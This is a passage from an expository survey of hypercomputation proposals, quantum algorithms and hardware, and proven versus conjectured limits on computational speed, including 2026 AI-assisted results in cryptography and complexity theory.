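General relativity offers a way to fit an infinite computation into a finite wait without speeding up the computer. Two travellers can part and meet again having aged by different amounts. In some solutions of Einstein's equations, known as Malament-Hogarth spacetimes, one traveller's path can last forever by its own clock, yet signals from every point on it can reach another traveller within a finite time.

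Mark Hogarth proposed sending a computer along an endless path while it runs a program, and programming it to signal if the program stops. An observer who reaches the right place without receiving a signal can conclude that the program never stops. Gábor Etesi and István Németi studied a version using a rotating, electrically charged black hole. The computer stays outside while the observer falls in. Before crossing an inner boundary, the observer receives every signal the computer will ever send.

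These calculations leave out quantum effects. *Limits to Computational Acceleration Imposed by Quantum Field Theory and Quantum Gravity* (Borsten and Kim, 2026) includes them. A black hole slowly evaporates by emitting radiation. We could keep it going by surrounding it with radiation at the same temperature, but the computer would be in this radiation too. Particles with enough energy to destroy the computer are rare, but over an infinite time one is almost certain to arrive. The computer's expected survival time is therefore finite. It grows roughly as e^(E/T), where E is the greatest energy the computer can withstand and T is the temperature, in the same units. If E is a hundred times T, this factor is about 10⁴³.

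If the computer has a finite lifetime, a signal would still show that the program had stopped, but the lack of a signal could mean either that the program runs for ever or that the computer has burned up.

Borsten and Kim find similar obstacles in several other spacetimes. They define the time advantage, α, as the computer's running time divided by the observer's waiting time, τ, and estimate that

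ln α ≤ constant × E × τ,

where ln is the natural logarithm and E is the energy that both the computer and the observer can survive. The formula allows an enormous speed-up but not an infinite one. Part of the argument, including the claim that the observer would burn up at the inner boundary, relies on unproved principles of quantum gravity. It is therefore a good reason to doubt these machines rather than a proof that they are impossible. Broersma and colleagues add that a computer running for ever might also need infinite memory.

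### Neural networks with infinitely precise weights

In the 1990s Hava Siegelmann and Eduardo Sontag showed that a finite neural network can compute functions that no Turing machine can, if its weights can be any real numbers. With rational weights (ordinary fractions), the network can compute no more than a Turing machine, so the extra power comes entirely from the infinitely many digits of the real weights.

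If all programs are numbered, a single number between 0 and 1 can record which of them stop. Its nth binary digit is 1 if program n stops and 0 if it doesn't. A network with this number as a weight can find out whether any given program stops by reading the digits in order. At each step, the digit is 1 if the current value is at least 0.5 and 0 otherwise, and the network then doubles the value and subtracts the digit. For example, if the weight is 0.1011 in binary, which is 0.6875 in decimal, the first digit is 1 and the next value is 0.375, so the second digit is 0.

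| Value | Digit | Next value |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6875 | 1 | 0.375 |
| 0.375 | 0 | 0.75 |
| 0.75 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0 |

Doubling the value also doubles any error in it. If the weight is too high by 0.07, the first value is 0.7575 and the second is 0.515, so the network reads the second digit as 1 instead of 0. Each further digit halves the error the network can tolerate.

| Digits read | Accuracy needed, roughly |
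|---|---|
| 10 | 1 part in 1,000 |
| 20 | 1 part in a million |
| 50 | 1 part in 10¹⁵ |
| 100 | 1 part in 10³⁰ |
| 1,000 | 1 part in 10³⁰¹ |

A component accurate to one part in a million therefore gives about 20 binary digits, and any computer can store a list of 20 answers. Averaging many readings helps if the noise is random and the weight does not drift. But each extra digit requires halving the error, which takes four times as many readings, so ten more digits take about a million times as many. Broersma and colleagues describe studies of idealised measuring experiments in which the time needed to read each further digit also grew exponentially.

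Noise also limits the network's memory. If each of 100 neurons can hold a million distinguishable values, the network has 10⁶⁰⁰ possible states. Because this number is finite, the network is weaker than a Turing machine.

Even without noise, someone would have to set the weight to the right value, which seems to require already knowing which programs stop. Jérémie Cabessa and Siegelmann later showed that rational weights are enough if they change over time. But Broersma and colleagues point out that the changes come from outside the network, so whatever supplies them would have to produce an uncomputable sequence.

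Continuous machines do not necessarily compute more than digital ones. *Analog and hybrid computing in the 21st century* (2026) reports that a standard mathematical model of analogue computers computes the same functions as Turing machines. The review attributes the apparent ability of other analogue models to compute more than a Turing machine to unlimited precision and noise-free constants.

### Kieu's quantum method

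Hilbert's tenth problem is to find a method for deciding whether any given polynomial equation has a solution in whole numbers. In 1970 Yuri Matiyasevich completed the proof that no program can do this. The problem is as hard as the halting problem. In the early 2000s the physicist Tien Kieu proposed a way to solve it with a quantum system.

Take the equation x² − 61y² = 1, and look for positive solutions. Kieu's method calls for a system in which the numbers of two kinds of particle represent x and y, and whose energy is (x² − 61y² − 1)². A square is never negative, so the lowest possible energy is zero if the equation has a solution and more than zero if it hasn't. To find the lowest-energy state, the experimenter starts with a different system whose lowest state is easy to prepare, and gradually turns it into the desired one. If H_B describes the energy of the first system and H_P that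 of the second, then at time t in a process lasting a total time T the energy is described by

H = (1 − t/T) H_B + (t/T) H_P.

By the adiabatic theorem of quantum mechanics, the system will very probably stay in its lowest-energy state if the change is slow enough. The experimenter then counts the particles and puts the numbers into the equation.

One difficulty with Kieu's proposal is that even a short equation's smallest solution can be very large. The smallest positive whole-number solution of x² − 61y² = 1 is x = 1,766,319,049 and y = 226,153,980. No program can calculate an upper limit on the smallest solution for every equation, because it could then determine whether each equation has a solution by trying every possibility up to the limit, and no program can do that. Kieu's apparatus would therefore need room for an unlimited number of particles, with unlimited energy.

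The other difficulty is knowing how slowly the process must run. No program can calculate a sufficient time in advance, because a Turing machine could then simulate the process for that long and solve the problem itself. Kieu proposed repeating the experiment with longer and longer times until one state turned up in more than half of the runs, and he argued that this must be the lowest-energy state. Warren Smith published counterexamples in which a higher-energy state passes this test. Kieu rejected Smith's objections, and Syropoulos (2008) sides with Kieu in *Some Thoughts on Hypercomputation*. Even if the test worked, Kieu's method would need unlimited energy.

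Adamyan, Calude and Pavlov (2003), in *Transcending the Limits of Turing Computability*, proposed another quantum approach. Their version of the halting problem has infinitely many stacks of coins, at most one of which contains false coins that are slightly too heavy. A detector has to test all the infinitely many stacks at once. If it clicks, there are false coins, and if it doesn't click within a calculated time, there are probably none. They put the word "device" in quotation marks because theirs is mathematical.

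### Fluids that simulate Turing machines

A physical system can be as hard to predict as a Turing machine without being any more powerful. In *Constructing Turing complete Euler flows in dimension 3*, Cardona, Miranda and colleagues (2020) constructed a fluid flow that can simulate any Turing machine. The fluid is ideal, with no viscosity, and fills a curved three-dimensional space. The flow pattern stays the same over time, but particles move along it. A particle's starting position encodes the contents of the tape, and its path follows the machine's steps. The machine stops if and only if the particle enters a certain region, so no program can tell, for every starting position, whether the particle will ever get there.

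This behaviour is undecidable, but it is not hypercomputation. Watching the particle, like watching a program run, can never show that it won't reach the region. *Provability vs. Execution* (2025) explains that a hypercomputing system would have to depend on the solution to an undecidable problem to get from one state to the next. The fluid doesn't, because its equations determine where the particle goes next. Only a question about the particle's whole infinite future is undecidable.

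Real fluids are weaker than Turing machines. A longer tape needs a more precisely specified starting position, and a real fluid's molecules limit that precision. *From Navier-Stokes millennium-prize problem to soft matter computing* (2022) reports that with viscosity, the same starting flow can simulate only a finite number of steps.

### The general objections and the replies

Martin Davis, a logician who helped prove that Hilbert's tenth problem is unsolvable, called hypercomputation a myth. He argued that these machines produce uncomputable results only because their designers put something uncomputable or infinite into them. That is clearly true of machines that use oracles or real-number weights. *Martin Davis* (2025), an overview of his work, records that he did not rule out a future discovery that would make an uncomputable quantity physically real.

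In *Practical Intractability*, Nayebi (2012) looked for an objection that would apply to all such machines, including ones nobody has thought of. He adopted the philosopher Gualtiero Piccinini's test, under which a physical process counts as a computation only if a finite observer can use it to get the values of a function. The observer must be able to choose the input, read the output and repeat the process, and the machine must be possible to build and reliable enough to finish. Random decay fails because nobody can choose which value it will produce. The black-hole computer would let an observer choose the input and read the output, but Nayebi considers it unlikely to be buildable or reliable.

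He also recounts an argument by Robin Gandy about analogue machines. Suppose an engineer wants to build a machine that solves the halting problem for the first million programs. Let B be the number of steps taken by the longest-running program that eventually halts. Gandy claimed that the engineer could not design the machine without knowing some upper limit on B. But anyone who knows such a limit, like anyone who knows a Busy Beaver number, can get the answers from an ordinary computer. Gandy offered this as a challenge rather than a proof, and he recognised that machines whose behaviour depends on a single quantum might be exceptions.

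Defenders of hypercomputation reply that physics, not logic, determines what machines can do. Copeland and Shagrir maintain that a function is computable only relative to some set of resources, and that a Turing machine has just one such set. They are right that the definition of a Turing machine does not determine what nature allows. Ord argues that physicists have been wrong before. Newton's physics, for example, wrongly allowed unlimited speeds and ruled out randomness. He adds that the failure so far to invent a hypercomputer is poor evidence that one is impossible.

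Ord's history can also support the opposite conclusion. Relativity ruled out arbitrarily fast machines, and quantum mechanics ruled out arbitrarily small ones. General relativity then seemed to allow infinite computations near black holes, but quantum effects now appear to prevent them. Physics could still change, but the case against hypercomputers now includes these physical limits as well as failed attempts to build them.

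Syropoulos argues that the Church-Turing thesis is false. One of his examples is Andrew Wiles's proof of Fermat's last theorem, which says that xⁿ + yⁿ = zⁿ has no solution in positive whole numbers when n is more than 2. Syropoulos writes that a Turing machine checking every case would never finish, so Wiles must have computed something uncomputable. But Wiles settled a single question, which is possible even when the general problem is undecidable, and a Turing machine searching through formal proofs would eventually settle it too.

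Syropoulos also cites trial-and-error machines, which may change their answers. For the halting problem, such a machine starts with the answer "runs for ever" and switches to "stops" if the program stops. Any laptop can run this procedure, and the final answer is always right. But Davis objected that a user who sees "runs for ever" cannot tell whether that answer is final.

### How could anyone check a hypercomputer?

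In 1958 Davis asked what we should conclude about a device from extraterrestrial visitors that seemed to compute an uncomputable function. The same question would arise if an AI system built a device and reported that the device solved the halting problem.

No finite set of answers could prove that a device computes more than a Turing machine. For any finite list of questions, some ordinary program has the correct answers stored in a table. *How to acknowledge hypercomputation?* (Leitsch, Schachner and Svozil, 2007) concludes that tests can disprove a claim that a device is a hypercomputer, since one wrong answer is enough, but can't prove it.

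The device could try to justify its answers. If it reports that a program stops, it can give the number of steps, although this may be far too large to check by running the program. If it reports that a program never stops, it could supply a proof. But no fixed, sound proof system contains a proof for every such program, because an ordinary computer could then solve the halting problem by running the program and searching for a proof at the same time. Interactive proofs, in which a weak checker questions a single more powerful machine, work only for problems in PSPACE (those solvable with polynomial memory), which do not include the halting problem.

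Leitsch and colleagues suggest testing the device on programs whose behaviour people have already proved. If it were always right and took no longer when the proofs were harder, this would suggest that it was not just searching for proofs. A good test would need plenty of programs that stop after an extremely long time, because a device that always answered "runs for ever" might score very well on the six-state Busy Beaver machines that are still undecided.

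An AI-built device would be especially hard to judge by its answers, because even an ordinary halting checker can keep improving. A very good checker and a hypercomputer could agree on every program that anyone ever tried. Inspecting the hardware would settle some cases, since a device containing only ordinary digital chips would not be a hypercomputer, however accurate its answers had been.

If the device contained something else, people would have to rely on a physical theory of how it worked. Ord points out that we already do this with ordinary computers. Nobody has tested a calculator on every possible sum, and we trust it partly because we understand its circuits. He argues that a well-tested theory predicting that the device solves the halting problem would justify the same kind of trust. The comparison is fair, but the theory would have to be right about an infinite quantity, such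 as unlimited precision or endless running time, and every experiment has finite precision and length. A theory that limited precision to a thousand digits would fit the same measurements, and under that theory the device would be an ordinary finite machine.

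## Quantum computers and other faster kinds of physical computation

Physics might also allow machines that compute only the functions ordinary computers can, but much faster. Under the extended Church-Turing thesis, their advantage is at most polynomial. For example, if a device solves a problem in n² steps, a Turing machine with random bits might need n⁶ steps, but not 2ⁿ.

For decades the extended thesis held for every computer anyone had designed. In 1981 the physicist Richard Feynman pointed out that the time an ordinary computer needs to simulate a quantum system seems to grow exponentially with the system's size. He suggested building computers out of quantum parts instead. Quantum computers are still the main challenge to the extended thesis and the clearest precedent for a new class of efficiently solvable problems. This class, called BQP, contains the yes-or-no problems that a quantum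 computer can solve in polynomial time with a small chance of error.

### Amplitudes and interference

A quantum bit, or qubit, has a number called an amplitude for each of the values 0 and 1. Measuring the qubit gives one of the two values, and the probability of each is the square of its amplitude. Unlike probabilities, amplitudes can be negative, so they can cancel. (They can also be complex numbers, but the examples here don't need that.)

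The Hadamard gate, a standard operation on one qubit, turns a 0 into amplitudes of 1/√2 for 0 and 1/√2 for 1. It turns a 1 into 1/√2 for 0 and −1/√2 for 1. Suppose a qubit starts as 0 and goes through the gate twice. It can reach 1 by two paths:

- 0 → 0 → 1, with amplitude 1/√2 × 1/√2 = 1/2
- 0 → 1 → 1, with amplitude 1/√2 × (−1/√2) = −1/2

Suppose a qubit starts as 0 and passes through a Hadamard gate twice. The two paths to 1 have amplitudes 1/2 and −1/2, which add up to 0, so the qubit never ends as 1. The two paths to 0 each have amplitude 1/2 and add up to 1, so the qubit always ends as 0, whereas a coin flipped twice would still be random.

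A set of n qubits has 2ⁿ amplitudes, one for each string of n bits, so 300 qubits have more amplitudes than the observable universe has atoms. But a measurement gives only one string, and if all the amplitudes are equal, this is no better than guessing. A quantum algorithm is useful only if the paths to wrong answers mostly cancel and the paths to right answers add up. Aaronson warns at the top of his blog against the misconception that a quantum computer simply tries every answer at once.

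### Shor's algorithm

In 1994 Peter Shor found a polynomial-time quantum algorithm for splitting a whole number into its prime factors. RSA, a widely used encryption method, depends on this being impractical for numbers with hundreds of digits. The algorithm turns factoring into the search for a repeating pattern. To factor 21:

1. Choose a number that has no factor in common with 21, such as 2.
2. Divide the powers of 2 by 21 and list the remainders: 2, 4, 8, 16, 11, 1, and then the same six again. The period is 6.
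3. It follows that 2⁶ − 1, which is 63, is a multiple of 21. It is also (2³ − 1)(2³ + 1), or 7 × 9.
4. Find the largest factor that 21 shares with 7, which is 7, and the largest it shares with 9, which is 3. These are the prime factors of 21.

Some choices in the first step fail, for instance because the period is odd, but a few attempts are usually enough.

An ordinary computer can do all of this quickly except find the period, which may have hundreds of digits. The quantum computer gives equal amplitudes to a long range of exponents and computes the remainder for all of them. If it then measures the remainder and gets 4, for example, only the exponents that produce 4 are left: 2, 8, 14 and so on, each one period apart. The computer next applies a quantum version of the Fourier transform, because measuring the exponent directly would give one of these at random, which wouldn't reveal the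 period. After the transform, the paths to most outcomes cancel, and an ordinary computer can work out the period from the outcomes that remain likely.

The best known classical method for factoring an n-bit number takes time that grows roughly as e to the power n^(1/3)(log n)^(2/3), according to *Factoring 2048 bit RSA integers with a half-million-qubit modular atomic processor* (2026). That time grows much faster than any polynomial, but nobody has proved that ordinary computers can't do better. Shor's algorithm therefore refutes the extended thesis only if factoring is hard for ordinary computers and engineers can build large quantum computers. Such cryptographic assumptions sometimes fail. On 5 December 2026, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI announced that, while testing unreleased models, their researchers had found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet.

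### Grover's search

Many search problems have no known pattern to exploit. In 1996 Lov Grover found a quantum algorithm that needs only a way to recognise the right answer. If there are N candidates and one is right, an ordinary computer has to test about half of them on average. Grover's algorithm works as follows:

1. Give every candidate the same amplitude, 1/√N.
2. Apply the test to all the candidates together, flipping the sign of the right one's amplitude.
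3. Reflect every amplitude about the average, so that an amplitude a becomes 2 × average − a.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 about (π/4)√N times, and then measure.

With four candidates, each amplitude starts at 1/2. The test changes the right candidate's amplitude to −1/2, which makes the average 1/4. Reflection about the average then turns each wrong amplitude into 2 × 1/4 − 1/2 = 0 and the right one into 2 × 1/4 + 1/2 = 1, so one round finds the answer with certainty. With eight candidates, two rounds are best, and a third lowers the chance of finding the answer.

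| Rounds | Chance of measuring the right candidate, out of eight |
|---|---|
| 0 | 12.5% |
| 1 | 78% |
| 2 | 95% |
| 3 | 33% |

When N is large, each early round adds about 2/√N to the right candidate's amplitude, so raising it to nearly 1 takes on the order of √N rounds.

An encryption key of 128 bits has 2¹²⁸ possible values. Grover's algorithm would find the right one in about 2⁶⁴ steps, which would take nearly 600 years at a billion steps a second. Trying every key on an ordinary computer at the same speed would take about 10²² years. Adding machines helps less than it does in an ordinary search. Dividing the keys among a million quantum computers would make the search only a thousand times faster. Doubling the key length to 256 bits raises the number of quantum steps to 2¹²⁸.

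### Why the square root is the limit

Charles Bennett, Ethan Bernstein, Gilles Brassard and Umesh Vazirani had already proved that no quantum algorithm of this kind can do fundamentally better. They compared what an algorithm does when no candidate is right with what it does when one is.

1. Suppose the algorithm uses the test T times, and run it first with no right candidate. At each use, the squares of the candidates' amplitudes add up to at most 1, so over the whole run they add up to at most T.
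2. Since there are N candidates, at least one of them has a share of no more than T/N.
3. Now make that candidate the right one. Each use of the test changes the computer's state by at most twice that candidate's amplitude at the time.
4. The algorithm's other steps are linear and preserve the size of any difference between two states. The changes can therefore add up, but nothing amplifies them. Their total is at most 2T/√N.
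5. The algorithm can detect the right candidate reliably only if this total is fairly large, so T must be at least some fixed fraction of √N.

With a trillion candidates and a thousand tests, for example, the difference is at most 0.002, which a measurement would almost never reveal.

The theorem applies to algorithms that learn about the candidates only by testing them. A real cipher has an internal design that another algorithm might exploit. The same is true of the NP-complete problems, the hardest problems in NP, which include the travelling salesman problem. A polynomial-time algorithm for any one of them would give polynomial-time algorithms for all of NP. *Spacetime Quasicrystals and Computational Complexity Theory in the Road Towards Quantum Gravity* (2026) notes that most researchers expect no such algorithm to exist for quantum computers, partly because these problems seem to lack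 the structure that exponential speed-ups need. A proof that no such quantum algorithm exists would also prove that P and NP differ.

AI recently helped clarify what structure is necessary. Aaronson (2026), in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)*, reports that a startup called Physical Superintelligence used an internal Claude model to prove a conjecture that he and Andris Ambainis posed in 2009. Suppose a quantum algorithm answers a yes-or-no question about a long string of random bits by making T look-ups in the string. The conjecture implies that an ordinary algorithm can find the same answer for most strings with a number of look-ups polynomial in T. The ordinary algorithm repeatedly looks up the bit that most influences the quantum algorithm's answer, until no bit has much influence.

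The result does not affect Shor's algorithm, which relies on a repeating pattern instead of random bits. It also covers only yes-or-no questions. In 2022 Takashi Yamakawa and Mark Zhandry showed that random bits do allow exponential speed-ups when the task is to find a solution.

### Why quantum computers compute no new functions

An ordinary computer can predict a quantum computer's answer without storing all 2ⁿ amplitudes, which would take an exponential amount of memory. It follows one path at a time, as in the Hadamard example. It multiplies the amplitudes along a path, adds the product to a running total, erases its working and starts on the next path. A circuit of 1,000 gates may have 2¹⁰⁰⁰ paths, but the computer needs space for only one of them and the total. It then squares the total to get the probability of that outcome, and does the same for each outcome that counts as a "yes".

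A classical computer can simulate a quantum computer in exponential time but with only polynomial memory, so every problem in BQP is also in PSPACE. A Turing machine can therefore compute every function that a quantum computer can. A proof that BQP is larger than P would also settle the famous open question of whether PSPACE is larger than P.

Grabowska and Gunia (2024), in *On quantum computing for artificial superintelligence*, trace the mistaken belief that quantum computers allow hypercomputation and so might set off an intelligence explosion. They argue against it by citing physical limits on how much information a finite space can hold and how much of a quantum state anyone can read. For the standard kind of quantum computer, the path-by-path simulation is enough to rule out hypercomputation.

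### Quantum hardware in late 2026

Heat, stray fields and imperfect controls easily disturb qubits, so engineers spread the information in one reliable "logical" qubit over several physical ones to detect errors and ideally correct them during the computation.

In November 2026 a team from IBM and the University of Chicago reported a 15-minute computation on 70 logical qubits. *A chilled processor finished a calculation in 15 minutes* (Rojas, 2026) reports that it included 2,415 two-qubit operations. The task, producing random strings with the probabilities set by a particular quantum circuit, has no practical use but seems to be beyond ordinary computers. According to *Sampling hard circuits with verifiably high fidelity* (2026), the team used 76 physical qubits, and the machine discarded runs in which it detected errors instead of correcting the errors. This cut the error rate per operation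 about tenfold. Discarding runs would not work for a very long computation, because almost every run would contain an error.

Checking such results is difficult. Google claimed in 2019 that its processor had done in about 200 seconds what would take a supercomputer 10,000 years, but better classical methods later undermined the comparison. Aaronson explained in *Updates!* that sampling experiments can be checked directly only up to about 50 qubits. The IBM and Chicago researchers checked their result indirectly, by also running a closely related circuit that ordinary computers can simulate. From that circuit's accuracy, they calculated that the hard circuit's final state had a fidelity of at least 0.349, where 1 would be a perfect match.

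The company Quantinuum has made progress on correcting errors. Its Helios processor reached a record-low failure rate of 0.0005% (Hughes 2026, *A new record in quantum error correction*). In December, the company announced that Helios had run a general-purpose, error-protected computation while graphics chips decoded the errors (Rehman 2026, *Quantinuum Demonstrates Real-Time GPU Decoding During Quantum Computation*).

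No quantum computer is yet large enough to break RSA with 2,048-bit keys. But the estimated number of physical qubits needed fell from about a billion in 2010 to about a million in 2025, because researchers found better algorithms and error-correcting codes. The table compares a 2019 estimate, described in *A Scenario-Based Evaluation of CRQC+AI Vulnerability Spectrum for TLS 1.3 Cryptographic Dependencies* (2026), with newer ones from *Shor's algorithm is possible with as few as 10,000 reconfigurable atomic qubits* (2026) and *Shor's algorithm compiled on cat qubits* (2026).

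| Design | Physical qubits | Time to factor a 2,048-bit number |
|---|---|---|
| Standard error-correcting code, 2019 | 20 million | 8 hours |
| Neutral atoms, 2026 | 102,000 | 97 days |
| Cat qubits, 2026 | 23,000 | 3.14 days |
| Cat qubits, 2026 | 611,000 | 1.25 hours |

Cat qubits are superconducting qubits designed to suppress one of the two main kinds of error, and the cat-qubit figures assume this kind never occurs. The neutral-atom figures also depend on machines that don't exist yet. Experimenters have trapped more than 6,000 atoms but shown general-purpose error-protected processing on only about 500.

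### An AI-found attack on structured lattices

Because Shor's algorithm threatens RSA, standards bodies have adopted encryption based on other problems. Many of the new systems use lattices, which are regular grids of points in hundreds of dimensions. Breaking them means solving a large set of linear equations whose right-hand sides contain small random errors. The main US standards, ML-KEM and ML-DSA, keep their keys short by using structured lattices, in which a few numbers determine the rest.

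On 30 November 2026, Anthropic published a quantum algorithm for certain structured-lattice problems. According to *Anthropic's quantum research is a reason to pay attention* (Otto, 2026), unreleased Claude models found it. A structured lattice has k blocks of size n. If k is fixed, the algorithm's running time is quasi-polynomial, roughly n to the power log n. This estimate ignores constants, which are enormous here.

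| n | n² | n^(log n) | 2ⁿ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | 2¹⁶ | 2⁶⁴ | 2²⁵⁶ |
| 1,024 | 2²⁰ | 2¹⁰⁰ | 2¹⁰²⁴ |
| 65,536 | 2³² | 2²⁵⁶ | 2⁶⁵⁵³⁶ |

Anthropic had briefed members of the Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), a panel of cryptographers, two weeks earlier. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) concludes that the algorithm is "galactic" for the current standards. Even 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations would be far too few to break the standards' smallest versions, and previously known attacks need vastly less computation. One reason is that the speed-up applies as n grows, but the standards keep n at 256 and increase k for more security. The running time also grows very quickly with k.

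The panel expects the attack to improve but doesn't know whether improvements will make real systems easier to break. It recommends continuing the switch to the new standards, since a quantum computer could break the old systems with far fewer resources. Ryan (2026) gives similar advice in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results* and tells organisations already using the new standards to do nothing for now.

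Aaronson (2026), in *Now It Can Be Told*, was more pessimistic, writing that the structured problems "can no longer be considered quantumly hard". He expects cryptographers to fall back on unstructured lattices, for which Anthropic found no better attack. Tsai (2026), in *Quasi-Polynomial Quantum Algorithms*, quotes a later update in which Aaronson said the effect on real encryption might depend strongly on whether anyone can reduce the resources needed to increase k. Aaronson was mostly writing about how the difficulty grows with size, while the panel was mostly writing about the sizes that people use.

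The AI system found a new algorithm for a kind of machine that people had already invented. The algorithm does not quite show that the problem is in BQP, because n^(log n) eventually outgrows every polynomial.

### Stronger models of computation

Theorists have also studied what computers could do if physics were different, or if known theories allowed more than experiments have shown. In the table, PP is the class of problems of deciding whether more than half of all candidate solutions work. It contains NP and lies inside PSPACE.

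| Model | What it could solve in polynomial time | What physics it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Postselection | Everything in PP | A way to avoid unwanted outcomes at no cost |
| Nonlinear quantum mechanics | NP-complete problems, including counting their solutions | A departure from quantum theory's linear equations |
| Closed timelike curves | Everything in PSPACE | Paths through spacetime that lead back to their own past |
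| Topological field theories | The same problems as a quantum computer | Particles in a thin layer whose state depends on how they have moved around one another |

Postselection means keeping only the runs of an experiment that have a chosen outcome. Even an ordinary computer with random bits could use it to solve NP-complete problems quickly if discarded runs took no time. Suppose a solution is a string of 20 bits. The computer picks a string at random and outputs "yes" if it is a solution. If it isn't, the computer keeps the run with probability 1 in 2⁴⁰ and outputs "no", and otherwise discards the run. If a solution exists, at least one run in 2²⁰ on average outputs "yes", so a kept run is at least a million times more likely to output "yes" than "no". If there is no solution, every kept run outputs "no". Aaronson proved in 2004 that quantum computers with postselection could efficiently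 solve exactly the problems in PP, again assuming that discarded runs took no time. In practice, discarded runs take as much time as any others, including in the IBM and Chicago team's work.

The proof that Grover's algorithm is optimal depends on linear steps, which cannot enlarge the difference between two states. In 1998 Daniel Abrams and Seth Lloyd showed that a suitable nonlinear operation could get around this limit. A quantum computer can test all 2ⁿ candidates together and leave a single qubit in one of two almost identical states, depending on whether any candidate works. The nonlinear operation could then double the difference repeatedly, making it easy to measure after about n rounds. Physicists have looked for nonlinear effects in precise experiments with atoms and found none. Some nonlinear versions of quantum mechanics would also allow signals to travel faster than light.

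With a closed timelike curve, a computer could send data into its own past. David Deutsch proposed in 1991 that this would not create paradoxes because the data entering the loop must match the data leaving it, if necessary as a mixture of possibilities. A computer could exploit this by sending a snapshot of a very long computation around the loop, together with one extra bit. On each pass, it advances the snapshot by one step. If the snapshot is the last one, the computer resets it to the first and sets the extra bit to the computation's answer. The only consistent state is an equal mixture of all the snapshots, each carrying the right answer, so the computer can read the result of an exponentially long computation after doing only one step of work.

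Todd Brun argued in *Computers with closed timelike curves can solve hard problems* that time loops would let computers solve hard problems, and Dave Bacon showed in *Quantum Computational Complexity in the Presence of Closed Timelike Curves* that they would let quantum computers solve NP-complete problems with polynomially many operations. Aaronson and John Watrous later showed that, under Deutsch's rule, ordinary and quantum computers with time loops could both solve exactly the problems in PSPACE, so a time loop would make quantum hardware redundant. Nobody knows whether physics allows such loops, and Stephen Hawking conjectured that it does not.

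Topological field theories describe systems in which only the overall pattern of particles' movements matters, like the pattern of a braid. Michael Freedman suggested in 1998 that such systems might solve problems harder than those in NP. In 2002 he, Alexei Kitaev and Zhenghan Wang proved that a quantum computer can simulate these systems efficiently. Measuring such a system gives only an approximate value for a quantity whose exact value would be extremely hard to compute. Machines of this kind might still be worth building, because small disturbances don't change a braid, but they couldn't efficiently solve any problem that other quantum computers can't.

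### Hardness as a physical principle

In *NP-complete Problems and Physical Reality*, Aaronson (2005) surveyed physical methods for solving NP-complete problems, ranging from soap bubbles to time travel. He expected none of them to work efficiently and proposed treating this failure as a principle. Soap films tend to minimise their area, so a film between two glass plates joined by pegs should in theory form the shortest network connecting the pegs. Finding that network is a hard problem, and when Aaronson tried the method, the film sometimes settled into a longer one.

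Other methods save time only by using more of another resource. For example, you could leave a computer running on Earth, travel at nearly the speed of light, and come back after it has done centuries of work. But the energy you need grows in proportion to the speed-up, so an exponential speed-up takes an exponential amount of energy.

Aaronson suggested that physicists might eventually treat the absence of efficient solvers for NP-complete problems as they treat the second law of thermodynamics or the ban on faster-than-light signals. A theory that allowed such solvers would then be suspect. *Semiclassical Gravity Efficiently Solves NP-Complete Problems* (2026) applies this test to theories in which matter is quantum but gravity is not. In these theories, gravity responds to the average state of the matter, which makes the equations nonlinear. The paper shows that they would allow NP-complete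 problems to be solved efficiently, and presents this as evidence against them.

The principle has some support besides the failures, because nonlinear quantum mechanics and time loops both face objections unrelated to computing. But if P turned out to equal NP, ordinary computers would violate the principle without any new physics. It would be risky to reject a theory only because it makes computers too powerful. A physicist who had treated the extended Church-Turing thesis as a law of nature would have had a reason to reject quantum mechanics. That example doesn't contradict Aaronson's version, because quantum computers are not known to solve NP-complete problems efficiently. Still, the principle is more useful as a warning that a theory may have a hidden flaw than as grounds for ruling the theory out.

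Quantum gravity is the most likely source of surprises about what physical systems can compute efficiently, because physicists have no accepted theory of it. In general relativity, the arrangement of matter affects which events can influence which others. In quantum mechanics, matter can be in several arrangements at once. In a theory that combined the two, events might have no definite order, and it would then be unclear what counts as one step of a computation. Computers in such a universe might efficiently solve problems outside BQP.

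The necessary physics might already be known. Physicists had the basic equations of quantum mechanics by the late 1920s, but nobody found Shor's algorithm until 1994. An AI system might find another unexpected use for an existing theory. For example, Borsten and Kim's estimate for computers near black holes rules out an infinite speed-up but not an exponential one. Nobody has designed a machine that could achieve an exponential speed-up this way.

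## Which limits on speed are proved and which are only believed

Some limits on speed are theorems, which no AI system can get around. But most claims that a problem is hard, including the claim that factoring is hard, are unproved hypotheses. In 2026 AI systems refuted several hypotheses that theorists had relied on for decades and proved a few others.

### The time hierarchy theorem

In 1965 Juris Hartmanis and Richard Stearns proved that computers can solve more problems if they have more time. Their proof adds a clock to the diagonal argument for the halting problem. For example, it shows that some problem takes more than order n² steps but not much more than n³:

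1. Write a program, D, whose input is the text of a program P. D runs P on P's own text for at most n³ steps, where n is the length of the text.
2. If P answers "yes" in that time, D answers "no". Otherwise D answers "yes".
3. Suppose a program Q always gives the same answers as D but needs only order n² steps. Add meaningless comments to Q's text until n is so large that D has time to finish running Q.
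4. D now gives the opposite of Q's answer on Q's own text, so Q doesn't always agree with D after all.

Unlike the contrary program in the halting proof, D always stops, so a computer can solve this problem, but not in order n² steps. The same argument shows that some problems take exponential time. In 1981 Aviezri Fraenkel and David Lichtenstein showed that chess on an n × n board is one of them, so no AI system will find a polynomial-time method for working out which side can win. The theorem doesn't limit play on the ordinary 8 × 8 board, which is a single finite case.

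P lies inside NP, NP lies inside PSPACE, and every problem in PSPACE can be solved in exponential time. Some problems can be solved in exponential time but not in polynomial time, so at least one of these classes must be larger than the one before it, but nobody has proved which.

### P versus NP

Nobody has managed to separate P from NP with a diagonal argument. A program that contradicts every polynomial-time program needs more than polynomial time itself, and its answers would also have to be quick to check, because that is what puts a problem in NP. Maier (2026), in *117 Agents, 457 Checked Lemmas and No Answer Yet*, lists three barriers, each of which rules out a whole family of proofs:

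- Relativization. In 1975 Theodore Baker, John Gill and Robert Solovay considered programs that can all consult the same oracle. Diagonal arguments work just as well for these programs. But P equals NP with some oracles and not with others, so an argument that works for every oracle can't settle the question.
- Natural proofs. In 1994 Alexander Razborov and Steven Rudich studied proofs that a function needs a large circuit, meaning a network of many logic gates. Such proofs usually find an easily recognised property that random functions have and functions with small circuits lack. But modern encryption uses functions that have small circuits and look random, and a test for the property would expose them. If secure encryption exists, proofs of this kind can't separate P from NP.
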